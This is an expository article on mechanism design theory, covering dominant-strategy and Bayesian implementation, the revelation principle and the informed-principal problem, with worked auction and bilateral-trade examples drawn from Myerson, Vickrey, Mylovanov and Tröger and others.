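# Dominant-strategy and Bayesian implementation when the principal has private information

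## What do dominant-strategy and Bayesian implementation ask of a mechanism?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know what each buyer would pay for a painting, and a village considering draining a marsh does not know what the drains are worth to each farmer. Either can ask, but a buyer may pay less by naming a low figure, and a farmer may get the drains at her neighbours' expense by understating their value to her.

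The field goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described an institution as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule that everyone knows assigns an outcome to each combination of messages. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, the requirement that telling the truth be in each participant's own interest. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's economics prize, says this addition made the theory widely useful because it accounted for self-interested people with private information.

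To *implement* an outcome is to find rules under which the participants bring it about. Under dominant-strategy implementation, each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Under Bayesian implementation, her strategy only has to be best on average, given her beliefs about the others. The difference matters more when the principal, who writes the rules, has private information, because her choice of rules may reveal it and change the participants' beliefs. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson 1983) was the first paper to set out this problem in general.

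### One seller, two bidders

The *principal* proposes the rules, and the *agents* accept or reject them and, if they accept, play by them. In the simplest useful case, the principal is a seller with one object and the agents are two bidders. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solved the case with any number of bidders, and the notation here is close to his.

A player's *type* is what she privately knows. Bidder 1's type, t₁, is the most she would pay for the object, and bidder 2's type, t₂, is the most he would pay. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the players' messages into an outcome and payments. In a sealed-bid auction the messages are bids, but they could also be answers to yes-or-no questions or the press of a button that stops a falling price. In a *direct mechanism*, a player can only report a type, truthfully or not.

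With two bidders, a direct mechanism consists of four functions of the reports r₁ and r₂. Bidder 1 gets the object with probability p₁(r₁, r₂) and pays x₁(r₁, r₂), and p₂ and x₂ are the probability and payment for bidder 2. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, but they can add up to less because the seller may keep the object.

Payoffs are linear in money. If bidder 1's value is t₁ and the reports are r₁ and r₂, her payoff is

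U₁(r₁, r₂ | t₁) = t₁ · p₁(r₁, r₂) − x₁(r₁, r₂).

A dollar is therefore worth the same to a bidder whether she wins or loses, and a half chance at an object she values at 80 is worth 40 in cash to her. The seller's payoff is the money she collects, minus her own value for the object (or her cost of supplying it) times the probability that she gives it up. A bidder who does not participate gets nothing and pays nothing, so her payoff is zero.

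### Two conditions on truth and two on taking part

A direct mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is best for an agent whatever the other players report. For bidder 1 this means

U₁(t₁, r₂ | t₁) ≥ U₁(r₁, r₂ | t₁), for every t₁, r₁ and r₂.

The inequality must hold for every report bidder 2 could make, including false ones, not just on average, so it doesn't depend on beliefs. If the seller also makes a report, for example of her cost, the inequality must hold for every report she could make as well.

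A direct mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and about their truthfulness:

E₂[U₁(t₁, t₂ | t₁)] ≥ E₂[U₁(r₁, t₂ | t₁)], for every t₁ and r₁.

E₂ is the average over bidder 2's possible types, weighted by how likely bidder 1 thinks each type is. She does not average over her own type because she knows it. The formula uses bidder 2's true type in place of his report, which expresses the assumption that he reports honestly.

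Truthfulness is no use if nobody turns up, so there are two matching conditions on participation. *Interim participation* says that a bidder who knows her own type, and has only beliefs about the other's, expects to do at least as well as by staying away:

E₂[U₁(t₁, t₂ | t₁)] ≥ 0, for every t₁.

*Ex post participation* says that she would still be content to have taken part after learning everyone's type:

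U₁(t₁, t₂ | t₁) ≥ 0, for every t₁ and t₂.

Call a mechanism that is dominant-strategy incentive compatible for the agents, and that also satisfies ex post participation, a *dominant-strategy mechanism*.

An inequality that holds for every t₂ also holds for any weighted average over t₂, so each belief-free condition implies its Bayesian counterpart. The converse is false for participation, for example in an auction where the higher of two bidders wins but both pay their bids. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to bid half the square of her value. A bidder with value 0.8 then bids 0.32 and wins with probability 0.8, so her expected payoff is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. When she loses, she still pays 0.32, so the auction satisfies the Bayesian participation condition but not the belief-free one.

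For truth-telling, Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, has an example that is worth going through with numbers. The principal is now a mediator, and the agents are a seller and a buyer. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, all equally likely and independent. If the reports are 0 and 100, the mediator has them trade for certain at 50. If they are 0 and 20, trade happens with probability 5/6 at a price of 20; if they are 80 and 100, with probability 5/6 at a price of 80. Otherwise there is no trade. A seller whose value is really 0 has these expected profits:

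| | Reports 0 (true) | Reports 80 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is 20 | 16.67 | 0 |
| Buyer's value is 100 | 50 | 66.67 |
| Average at even odds | 33.33 | 33.33 |

The lie gains nothing on average, so the plan is Bayesian incentive compatible. But Myerson points out that this relies on the two traders talking to the mediator separately, because a seller who found out that the buyer had reported 100 would do better to lie. In the same table, honesty is worth 16.67 more than lying against the reluctant buyer and 16.67 less against the keen one, so even a hint that raised the chance of the keen buyer to 51% would make the seller lie.

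### The second-price and the first-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) gave the argument for bidding one's full value. Suppose bidder 1's value is 0.8. If the other bid is 0.6, any bid above 0.6 wins at a price of 0.6, so bidding below 0.8 cannot lower the price and might lose her a gain of 0.2. If the other bid is 0.9, she can win only by bidding above 0.9, and she would then pay 0.1 more than the object is worth to her. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. The argument requires no guess about bidder 2, and she never pays more than her value when she bids it, so the auction is a dominant-strategy mechanism.

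In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid. Bidding full value now guarantees a gain of zero, and each bidder has to weigh a better price against a lower chance of winning. Let there be two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose bidder 2 bids half his value. His bid is then uniform between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b. Bidder 1 expects

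(t₁ − b) · 2b,

which is largest at b = t₁/2. Half the value is thus a best reply to half the value. Vickrey showed that this equilibrium is unique, and that with N bidders the fraction is (N − 1)/N.

That rule depends on the belief. Suppose bidder 1, with value 0.8, learns that bidder 2's value is at most 1/2. If he still bids half his value, his bid cannot exceed 0.25. By bidding 0.25 she wins for certain and gains 0.55, while her old bid of 0.4 would gain her only 0.4. In the second-price auction she would still bid 0.8 after learning this.

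The seller may not care which auction she runs. In this uniform example, the bidder with the higher value wins under both sets of rules, and Shi's (2014) *Introduction to Mechanism Design* gives the average revenue as 1/3 either way. The second-price winner pays the lower value, which averages 1/3. The higher value averages 2/3, and the first-price winner pays half of it. Second-price revenue has four times the variance, however. Average revenue is the same in both auctions because the bidders are symmetric. Vickrey also solved an asymmetric case, in which everyone knows that bidder 2's value is a fixed number a, and found that the first-price auction brings in more when a is above about 0.43 and less when it is below.

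The second-price auction reliably saves bidders effort, since none of them has to study the others. Still, according to Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes, online advertising auctions used a second-price model for about a decade and then moved to first-price.

### The revelation principle

The conditions above apply only to direct mechanisms, and the first-price auction looks like a counterexample to their usefulness: nobody in it tells the truth, and it works well enough. A designer who wants the best possible mechanism would seem to have to search through every game anyone could invent. The *revelation principle* removes the need. It comes in two versions:

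- If some mechanism has an equilibrium in dominant strategies, there is a direct mechanism that is dominant-strategy incentive compatible and gives the same outcome and payments for every combination of types.
- If some mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each agent's strategy is best on average given her beliefs and the others' strategies, there is a direct mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible and gives the same outcome and payments for every combination of types.

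Allan Gibbard published the first version in 1973, and several economists extended it to Bayesian equilibrium independently over the next few years.

Both proofs use the same construction. In the old mechanism, which may allow any messages, bidder 1 sends m₁(t₁) in equilibrium when her type is t₁, and bidder 2 sends m₂(t₂) when his type is t₂. In the new mechanism, the seller asks each bidder for a type, works out the message that a bidder of that type would have sent, applies the old rules to those messages, and carries out the result. If both bidders are truthful, the outcome is the same as before.

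We still need to check that bidders will report truthfully in the new mechanism. In the Bayesian version, when bidder 2 sent m₂(t₂) in the old mechanism, m₁(t₁) was at least as good for bidder 1 on average as any other message, including m₁(r₁), the message of some other type r₁. Reporting r₁ in the new mechanism just sends m₁(r₁) in the old one, so reporting t₁ is at least as good on average as reporting r₁, which is the Bayesian condition. In the dominant-strategy version, m₁(t₁) was at least as good as m₁(r₁) against every message bidder 2 could send, including every m₂(r₂), so the belief-free condition holds. Participation carries over too, because the payoffs have not changed. As Myerson put it in the auction paper, a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller could already have gained by "lying to himself" in the original game.

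The Brown notes apply the construction to an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. A bidder wants to win whenever twice the other bid is below her value, so bidding half her value is dominant. If bidders instead report their values and the seller halves them, the winner pays twice half of the other's value, as in the ordinary second-price auction. In the first-price auction with uniform values, the seller again halves each report, but the winner pays half of her own report. A bidder who reports r₁ wins with probability r₁ and pays r₁/2 if she wins, so her average payoff is t₁r₁ − r₁²/2, which is largest at r₁ = t₁. Honesty is therefore best on average, but not against every report the other bidder might make. A bidder with value 0.8 who knew that the other had reported 0.2 would report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of 0.4.

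A principal can therefore restrict her search to truthful direct mechanisms without excluding any outcome she could achieve. The principle also helps in proving impossibility, because if no truthful direct mechanism gives an outcome, no mechanism does. She need not use a direct mechanism in practice, though. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare remark that direct mechanisms are rare and that an indirect one may be simpler or less vulnerable to collusion. badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, adds that agents may not trust the operator enough to reveal fully what they would pay.

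### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs start from one selected equilibrium of the old mechanism and show that truth-telling is an equilibrium of the new one, but not that it is the only one. The MIT notes make the selection explicit in their timeline, where the principal offers the agents a mechanism together with an equilibrium to play.

Even the second-price auction has other equilibria. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, bidder 1 always bids 1, and bidder 2 always bids 0. Bidder 1 wins, pays nothing, and has no reason to change. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding at least 1, and would then pay 1 for an object worth at most 1 to him. This is therefore an equilibrium, yet the seller earns nothing and the object often goes to the wrong person. Bidders who stick to their dominant strategies will never end up there. That is a fair reason for confidence in the truthful equilibrium,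 but it rests on how bidders behave and is not part of the theorem. There is no such reason for confidence in Bayesian mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a trading game, the double auction, with uncountably many equilibria, some as efficient as incentives permit and some in which all the gains from trade are lost.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, distinguish two standards. A direct mechanism *truthfully implements* a goal if truth-telling is an equilibrium and its outcome meets the goal. The stricter standard requires every equilibrium to meet the goal. Where the goal picks a single outcome for each combination of types, this is *full implementation*. They warn that converting a mechanism into its direct equivalent can lose the stricter property, because the direct version may have equilibria that miss the goal and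 that the original lacked. The revelation principle shows only that some equilibrium gives the outcome, not that every equilibrium does.

The Bayesian proof also holds beliefs fixed. The same average E₂ makes m₁(t₁) bidder 1's best message in the old mechanism and truth her best report in the new one, so her beliefs about bidder 2 must be the same in both. The seller must also know those beliefs to work out the equilibrium messages, a requirement that Dasgupta and colleagues count among the approach's drawbacks. The dominant-strategy proof does not use E₂, and according to the MIT notes, its outcome stays the same even if the agents' beliefs differ from one another.

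Treating beliefs as fixed assumes that the designer has no private information. Myerson's auction paper makes this assumption about the seller, so all the bidders know what the object is worth to her. Her choice of auction therefore reveals nothing to them, whereas a seller with private information might reveal part of it by changing the mechanism.

How much the principal's private information matters to the bidders depends on what it is about. With *private values*, the principal's type does not enter the agents' payoffs directly. The standard case is the seller's own cost, since the painting is worth t₁ to bidder 1 whatever the seller paid for it. With *common values*, the principal's type does enter the agents' payoffs directly. If the seller knows whether the painting is an old master or a copy, bidder 1's value becomes v₁(t₁, s), where s is what the seller knows. Myerson made the same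 distinction for information held by bidders, separating uncertainty about preferences from uncertainty about quality. He also cautioned that, under private values, news about another player may change a bidder's bid even though it doesn't change her valuation. The same is true of news about the seller. A buyer who learns that the seller is desperate may well offer less for the painting, though she values it as much as before.

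## Why is designing a mechanism harder when the designer has private information?

A desperate seller who wants to hide her desperation has to propose the same terms as a seller who is in no hurry, but she may prefer different terms. Myerson described this dilemma in 1983. If a principal wants to conceal what he knows, "his selection of mechanism must not depend on his information", but that information may affect which mechanism he prefers.

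A designer without private information can search the truthful and acceptable direct mechanisms for the one that pays her most on average. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, explain why an informed principal can't do this. Her proposal signals her type to the agents, and their beliefs about her type affect how they behave in the mechanism. Which mechanisms are truthful and acceptable therefore depends on what she proposes. Their example is a seller who knows the quality of her good and offers a warranty. A buyer may pay more both for the warranty itself and because she takes the offer as a sign that the good is better.

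In that example the buyer cares about quality for its own sake, but beliefs also matter under private values. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal: The Quasi-Linear Private-Values Case* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2013) explains why. If the principal hides her type and then plays in the mechanism herself, the agents' beliefs about her type affect what they expect her to do there. A buyer who thinks the seller's cost is low expects her to ask for little and bids accordingly.

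### The mechanism-selection game

Economists model the proposal as a move in a game. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal: Pure-Strategy Equilibria for a Common Value Model* (Tisljar, 2002) breaks this game into six steps for the case where only the principal has private information. When both sides have private information, the game runs as follows.

1. Chance draws every player's type from distributions that everyone knows, and each player learns only her own type.
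2. The principal proposes a mechanism.
3. The agents see the proposal and update their beliefs about the principal's type.
4. The agents decide simultaneously whether to accept. If even one refuses, the disagreement outcome follows, which in a sale means no trade and no payment.
5. If all of them accept, the principal and the agents simultaneously send their messages.
6. The mechanism turns the messages into an outcome, and the players receive their payoffs.

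The agents form beliefs at step 3. They use these beliefs at step 4 to judge whether the mechanism is worth joining and at step 5 to choose a message. The principal has to anticipate both uses at step 2.

Buyers update their beliefs about the seller's cost by Bayes' rule. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be low or high, a low-cost seller always proposes an auction, and a high-cost seller proposes an auction one time in three and otherwise posts a price. A buyer who sees an auction should then believe the cost is low with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, while a buyer who sees a posted price knows the cost is high. If high-cost sellers also always proposed an auction, the buyer would learn nothing from the proposal, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

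The usual solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. At every step, each player's choice must be best for her given her beliefs and the others' strategies, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule doesn't apply after a proposal that no type of principal makes in equilibrium, because it would then divide zero by zero.

Nishimura (2019), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, drops the separate acceptance step and instead gives the buyer, in every mechanism, a message that always leads to no trade and no payment. Tisljar points out that when there are several agents, the acceptance step can lead them to turn down a mechanism that all of them would prefer. One refusal blocks the mechanism, so an agent who expects somebody else to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. For some of his results, he has to assume that this doesn't happen.

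It is also unclear which mechanisms the principal should be allowed to propose. Myerson allowed any mechanism with finitely many possible messages. The choice matters because the theory needs an equilibrium after every allowed proposal, including those that nobody makes. Without one, we cannot determine what a principal would get by making that proposal.

### A posted price against a double auction

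Suppose a seller has one object and faces a single buyer. Her cost of giving it up, c, and his value for it, v, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they trade at price p, she gains p − c and he gains v − p. If they don't trade, both get zero.

She could post a price p and let the buyer take it or leave it. He takes it if v is at least p, which has probability 1 − p, so she expects

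(p − c)(1 − p).

The seller's expected profit is largest when p is halfway between c and 1, at p = (1 + c)/2. The price then exceeds her cost by (1 − c)/2, the buyer accepts with probability (1 − c)/2, and her expected profit is (1 − c)²/4. The buyer can decide whether to accept without any belief about c. If he knows her cost, no mechanism gives her a higher expected profit, according to an earlier version of Mylovanov and Tröger's 2013 paper.

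She could also propose a double auction. The two of them bid at the same time and trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, at a price halfway between the two, as in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989). Call the seller's bid her ask. If both hold their prior beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which both use linear rules, a result that goes back to Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson in 1983:

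- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4;
- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

To check the seller's rule, look at the auction from her side. The buyer's bid is uniform between 1/12 and 3/4. If she asks a, the bid beats her ask with probability (3/2)(3/4 − a). When it does, it lies on average halfway between a and 3/4, which makes the average price 3a/4 + 3/16. Her expected profit is therefore

(3/2)(3/4 − a)(3a/4 + 3/16 − c),

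and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = 2c/3 + 1/4. The same calculation for the buyer, who faces asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, gives his rule.

Under these rules they trade whenever v is at least c + 1/4, so a seller with cost c below 3/4 sells with probability 3/4 − c. When she sells, the price exceeds her cost by (3/4 − c)/2 on average, so her expected profit is (3/4 − c)²/2. A seller with a cost of 3/4 or more earns nothing.

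| Seller's cost | Best posted price earns | Double auction earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.75 | 0.016 | 0 |

A seller with cost 0 earns 9/32 in the auction and 1/4 with a posted price. The posted price is 1/2, and half of all buyers accept it. In the auction she asks only 1/4 and sells with probability 3/4, at an average price of 3/8. She earns more in the auction because the buyer doesn't know her ask. A buyer with value 1 bids 3/4 because he thinks the ask could be as high as 11/12. If he knew the ask was 1/4, he would bid 1/4.

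Yilankaya (1999), in *A note on the seller's optimal mechanism in bilateral trade*, gave an example in which some sellers would earn more from an auction than from a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Economists had generally believed that such an offer was the seller's best mechanism in problems like this one, where both sides have private information. In the example, the two payoffs are equal for a seller whose cost c satisfies (3/4 − c)/√2 = (1 − c)/2, which gives c ≈ 0.146. Sellers with lower costs prefer the auction, and the other 85% prefer to post a price.

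If, in the mechanism-selection game, sellers with costs below 0.146 propose the auction and the rest post prices, a buyer who sees an auction knows that the cost is below 0.146. But the sellers' gain was calculated on the assumption that he thinks the cost could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the old rule, sellers with such low costs ask between 0.25 and about 0.348, so a buyer who expects those asks has no reason to bid more than 0.348, even if the object is worth 1 to him and he would previously have bid 0.75. The seller would then want to change her ask as well. A seller with cost 0 could earn at most 1/4 if the buyer knew her cost, so her extra 1/32 comes entirely from his uncertainty about it, and her proposal removes most of that uncertainty. This leaves open whether any of the gain survives.

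### The inscrutability principle

The seller can keep her proposal from revealing her information by offering the same mechanism whatever her type and making her choice afterwards, inside the mechanism, when it is too late for the buyer to react. Myerson showed that this is always possible and called the result the *inscrutability principle*. For any equilibrium of the mechanism-selection game in which different types of the principal propose different mechanisms, there is another in which all types propose the same mechanism and every combination of types leads to the same outcome.

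The proof builds that single mechanism. Let the seller's cost take finitely many values, with prior probabilities π(c). Suppose that in the original equilibrium a seller with cost c proposes mechanism m₁ with probability σ₁(c), m₂ with probability σ₂(c), and so on. The overall probability that the buyer sees mₖ is

Pₖ = Σ π(c) σₖ(c),

where the sum runs over all costs. After seeing it, he believes that the cost is c with probability

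πₖ(c) = π(c) σₖ(c) / Pₖ.

Once the buyer holds the belief πₖ, what follows is an ordinary Bayesian game with fixed beliefs, and the usual revelation principle applies to it. So let mₖ be a direct mechanism that is truthful and acceptable when the buyer believes πₖ. (If some buyers were going to refuse the original mechanism, the direct version gives them no trade and no payment.)

Now define a grand mechanism M. The buyer reports his value. At the same time, the seller privately picks one of the mechanisms m₁, m₂, … and reports her cost. The mechanism she picked then determines the outcome from the two reports. Suppose every seller proposes M, so the buyer learns nothing from the proposal and keeps his prior belief. Suppose too that a seller with cost c picks mₖ with the same probability σₖ(c) as before.

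Picking mₖ and reporting a cost in M gives the seller the same payoff as proposing mₖ and then reporting that cost. Her options and payoffs are unchanged, so the choices that were best before are still best.

For the buyer, write Uₖ(r | v) for his expected payoff in mₖ when his value is v, he reports r and he believes πₖ. In M he doesn't know which mechanism the seller has picked. He expects mₖ with probability Pₖ, and given that she picked it, his belief about her cost is πₖ. His expected payoff from reporting r is therefore

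P₁ U₁(r | v) + P₂ U₂(r | v) + …

Each mₖ is truthful at its own belief, so each term, and therefore the sum, is largest when r = v. Each mₖ is also acceptable at its own belief, so each Uₖ(v | v) is at least zero and the buyer is willing to accept M.

The remaining case is a seller who proposes something other than M. Let the buyer react to any such proposal as he would have in the original equilibrium. No seller could gain by deviating in that equilibrium, and every seller earns the same in M as she did there, so no seller gains by deviating from M.

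Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) give an example with two types of principal. When the agents are sure they face the first type, one mechanism gives the first type a payoff of 1 and the second type 0. When they are sure they face the second type, another mechanism gives the first type 0 and the second type 2. A principal who can choose privately between the two mechanisms after the agents have accepted gets 1 if she is the first type and 2 if she is the second, whatever the agents believed beforehand.

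Posted prices illustrate the construction. If every seller posts her own best price, a buyer who sees p can work out her cost, c = 2p − 1. Instead, all sellers could propose the same rule: the buyer agrees to take part, the seller then names a price, and the buyer says yes or no. The proposal now reveals nothing, and the prices and trades are the same as before. Bedard (2013), in *Essays on Mechanism Design and the Informed Principal Problem*, describes a similar arrangement between a law firm that knows how hard a case is to win and an attorney who doesn't. The firm can offer a set of contracts, with bonuses that depend on how hard the case is, and choose one after the attorney has accepted, instead of offering one fixed wage.

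Combining the proposals can also make new outcomes possible. In M the buyer's conditions only have to hold for the weighted sum, so he may accept M even if he would refuse m₁ alone, provided that m₂ makes up for it. According to Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), this is how a principal can sometimes extract more than she could if the agents knew her type.

The proof relies on the principal being able to send a message inside the mechanism. Galperti (2012), in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*, points out that the principle fails when she has to leave the final choice entirely to the agent, since she then has no later opportunity to use what she knows. He also shows that it fails when several principals deal with the same agent. In his example, the first principal has two equally likely types, and both she and the agent want the agent's choice with a second principal to match her type. If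 her two types propose different mechanisms, the agent can tell them apart and always makes the matching choice. If they propose the same mechanism, he has to choose without knowing her type and sometimes gets it wrong. A private choice inside her own mechanism comes too late to inform his choice with the second principal.

The principle can also fail when the payoff from refusing depends on what the players believe. The proof used the fact that a buyer who refuses gets zero whatever he believes, as in an ordinary sale. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (Balzer and Schneider, 2022) studies cases where this is false, such as a settlement offer in a legal dispute. If a party refuses to settle, there is a trial, and each side's conduct at the trial depends on what it has inferred about the other's case. A principal may then gain from revealing something through her proposal, because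 it makes refusal less attractive to the others. Balzer and Schneider show that the principle holds again if the players can deposit information in advance, to be released in garbled form only after a refusal.

### What the principle leaves open

The inscrutability principle lets us study every equilibrium as if all types proposed the same mechanism, but it doesn't determine which one. In the trading example, all sellers could propose the rule under which the seller names a price, or all could propose the double auction. In direct form, both mechanisms are truthful and acceptable at the prior belief, and neither proposal reveals anything about the seller's cost. Sellers with costs below 0.146 prefer that everyone propose the auction, and the rest prefer that everyone propose the posted price.

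Averaged over costs, the posted price yields 1/12 (about 0.083) and the auction yields 9/128 (about 0.070), so a seller who had to commit before learning her cost would choose the posted price. But she proposes a mechanism after learning her cost, and if that cost is 0, she prefers the auction. The earlier version of Mylovanov and Tröger's 2013 paper treats this as a problem of time inconsistency, separate from the leak of information.

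The principle also doesn't determine what the agents believe if the principal proposes something else. When all types are supposed to propose M, any other proposal has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict the belief that follows. Under Nishimura's definition of equilibrium, all seller types can pool on a mechanism f if, for every alternative G, there is some belief about the seller's type, and some equilibrium of G at that belief, that leaves no type better off than in f. The same belief has to deter every type, because the buyer can't see which type is deviating. Subject to that restriction, the theorist can choose any belief and any equilibrium of G.

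This freedom can protect poor mechanisms. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) use the example of a worker who proposes terms to an employer and knows her own productivity, which is 2 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. Her payoff is her wage minus the task level divided by her productivity, and the employer's payoff is her productivity minus the wage, so a higher task level lowers her payoff without raising his. Under one mechanism, the worker chooses, after the employer has accepted, between a wage of 1 with task level 0 and a wage of 2 with task level 1. The less productive worker gets 1 either way, so she is willing to take the first option. The more productive worker takes the second and gets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. The employer breaks even on both.

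Another mechanism pays everyone 1.75 with task level 0. The employer breaks even on average, and both types of worker are better off. Yet there is an equilibrium in which both types propose the first mechanism. If the employer concludes from any other proposal that the worker's productivity is 1, he will reject any mechanism that gives the less productive worker more than 1 or the more productive worker more than 1.5. Mylovanov and Tröger consider it implausible that a principal would stay with a mechanism that is worse for all her types. Myerson's neutral optimum and several later criteria are attempts to select among the equilibria.

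The choice of equilibrium after an unexpected proposal matters even when the buyer's belief doesn't change. In the double auction, it is also an equilibrium for the seller always to ask 1 and the buyer always to bid 0. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing alone. If they play this way whenever the seller unexpectedly proposes a double auction, she will not want to propose one, whatever her cost. That would be an unconvincing defense of the posted price, since it would deter a good proposal as easily as a bad one.

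Suppose instead that they play the linear equilibrium whenever the buyer keeps his prior belief. Sellers with costs below 0.146 would then propose the auction instead of posting a price. The buyer could reasonably conclude from the proposal that the seller's cost is below 0.146, or even suspect that it is close to 0. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits either belief, but it also permits him to keep his prior belief that the cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the low-cost seller's payoff of 9/32 depends on his doing so. Mylovanov and Tröger (2008), in *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Privacy of Information*, make the general point that an equilibrium may require agents to abandon their prior beliefs when they see an unexpected proposal, and they cite Yilankaya's example as a case of it.

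## Which part of the revelation principle fails when the principal is informed?

A buyer who sees an unexpected proposal could hold many beliefs about the seller, and he may play her mechanism differently under each. The revelation principle holds for any one of these beliefs, but it no longer gives an informed principal a way to find her best mechanism.

The usual proof of the revelation principle still works if the agents' belief about the principal's type is held fixed, because that belief is then the same in the original mechanism and the direct one. So at any fixed belief, every equilibrium of every mechanism can be replicated by a truthful direct mechanism in which the principal reports a type alongside the agents.

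The next step, choosing the best mechanism from the list of truthful and acceptable direct mechanisms, fails. The list depends on the agents' beliefs about the principal's private information, and the principal's proposal affects those beliefs.

By the inscrutability principle, we can assume that all types of the principal propose the same mechanism, so the agents keep their prior belief. Every equilibrium outcome can therefore be implemented by a direct mechanism that is incentive compatible and individually rational under the prior. But not every outcome of such a mechanism is an equilibrium outcome, because some type of the principal may do better by proposing something else. To rule that out, we need to know what she would earn after a different proposal, when the agents may no longer hold the prior. Mylovanov and Tröger (2009) explain in *Informed principal problems in generalized private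 values environments* that direct mechanisms are enough to describe what happens in equilibrium, but that for any other proposal one must consider its equilibria at all possible beliefs.

### One proposal, several direct mechanisms

The same paper gives an example in which a principal and an agent each own half of a company. A half is worth 0 or 3 to the principal and 1 or 2 to the agent, and the agent's two values are equally likely. The agent believes that the principal's value is 0 with probability α.

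Suppose the principal proposes a fixed price at which, once the agent has agreed, she will choose whether to sell her half or buy his. At a price of 1 or 2, she will sell if her value is 0 and buy if it is 3. At a price of 1, an agent with value 1 breaks even whichever she does, so assume he accepts. An agent with value 2 gains 1 if she sells and loses 1 if she buys, so his expected gain is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and he accepts only if α is at least 1/2. The same reasoning for a price of 2 completes the table.

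| Price | Agent's belief | Who accepts | Principal with value 0 earns | Principal with value 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α ≥ 1/2 | Both agent types | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | α < 1/2 | Only value 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | α ≤ 1/2 | Both agent types | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | α > 1/2 | Only value 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each row is a different direct mechanism, although there are only two proposals. A price of 1 corresponds to the direct mechanism "trade whatever the agent reports" at one belief and "trade only if he reports 1" at another.

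Now let the prior be α = 0.6, and suppose both types of principal are expected to propose a price of 1, which pays them 1 and 2. If the agent kept his prior, a price of 2 would pay them 1 and 0.5, so neither would gain by proposing it. But the proposal may change his belief. If he took the higher price as a sign that the principal probably wants to buy, α would fall below 1/2, both agent types would accept, and a principal with value 0 would earn 2 instead of 1. If he took it as a sign that the principal wants to sell, a principal with value 0 would still earn 1. Selling is the more sensible inference, because a principal with value 3 already earns 2 and can never earn more than 1 from the higher price. With that inference, neither type gains by switching to a price of 2. Showing this required computing payoffs from the rival proposal at beliefs other than 0.6, and a full proof has to do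 the same for every rival mechanism.

Mylovanov and Tröger's proof uses an auxiliary game for each rival mechanism. Each type of the principal either takes her payoff from the original mechanism or proposes the rival. If she proposes it, the agents accept or refuse, and then the rival is played if they accept. An equilibrium of this game gives a belief about which types propose the rival and a consistent way of playing it. If no type gains in that equilibrium, the rival does not undermine the original mechanism.

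A dominant-strategy mechanism avoids the difficulty as long as values are private. Agents find it best to accept and tell the truth whatever they believe about the principal, so a table like the one above would need only one row for it. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) prove that, as a consequence, if a list of payoffs for the principal's types is feasible at every belief, no equilibrium gives any type less than her payoff on that list. She could always propose the mechanism that yields those payoffs, and it would work whatever the agents inferred about her.

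### Which proposals should the theory allow?

If every rival mechanism matters, the theory has to define which mechanisms count as rivals. An uninformed designer can ignore this question because direct mechanisms can implement anything that other mechanisms can. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) describe two answers.

In Myerson's definition, a mechanism gives each player a finite set of messages, may pass information privately back to individual players, and then carries out a public outcome. Players may also take private actions, which they choose at the same time as their messages. After any proposal, the players must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies.

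The other approach goes back to Maskin and Tirole's *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (1990), which modelled private values as a three-stage game of proposal, acceptance or refusal, and execution. Their *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (1992) used the same stages for common values. They restricted the payoffs that a mechanism can lead to rather than listing the permitted game forms. The principal must have at least one equilibrium payoff at every belief, the set of these payoffs must have no gaps, and it must not lose its limit points as beliefs shift.

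The existence proof depends on the condition about gaps. The agents' belief after a proposal has to agree with the principal's reasons for making it, and the theorem that guarantees such agreement (Kakutani's fixed-point theorem) requires sets without gaps. Suppose a mechanism has two equilibria at some belief, one paying the principal 1 and the other 3. If the players let a public random draw, such as a coin toss, decide which equilibrium they play, any average payoff between 1 and 3 becomes possible. Maskin and Tirole assumed that the players can use such a draw.

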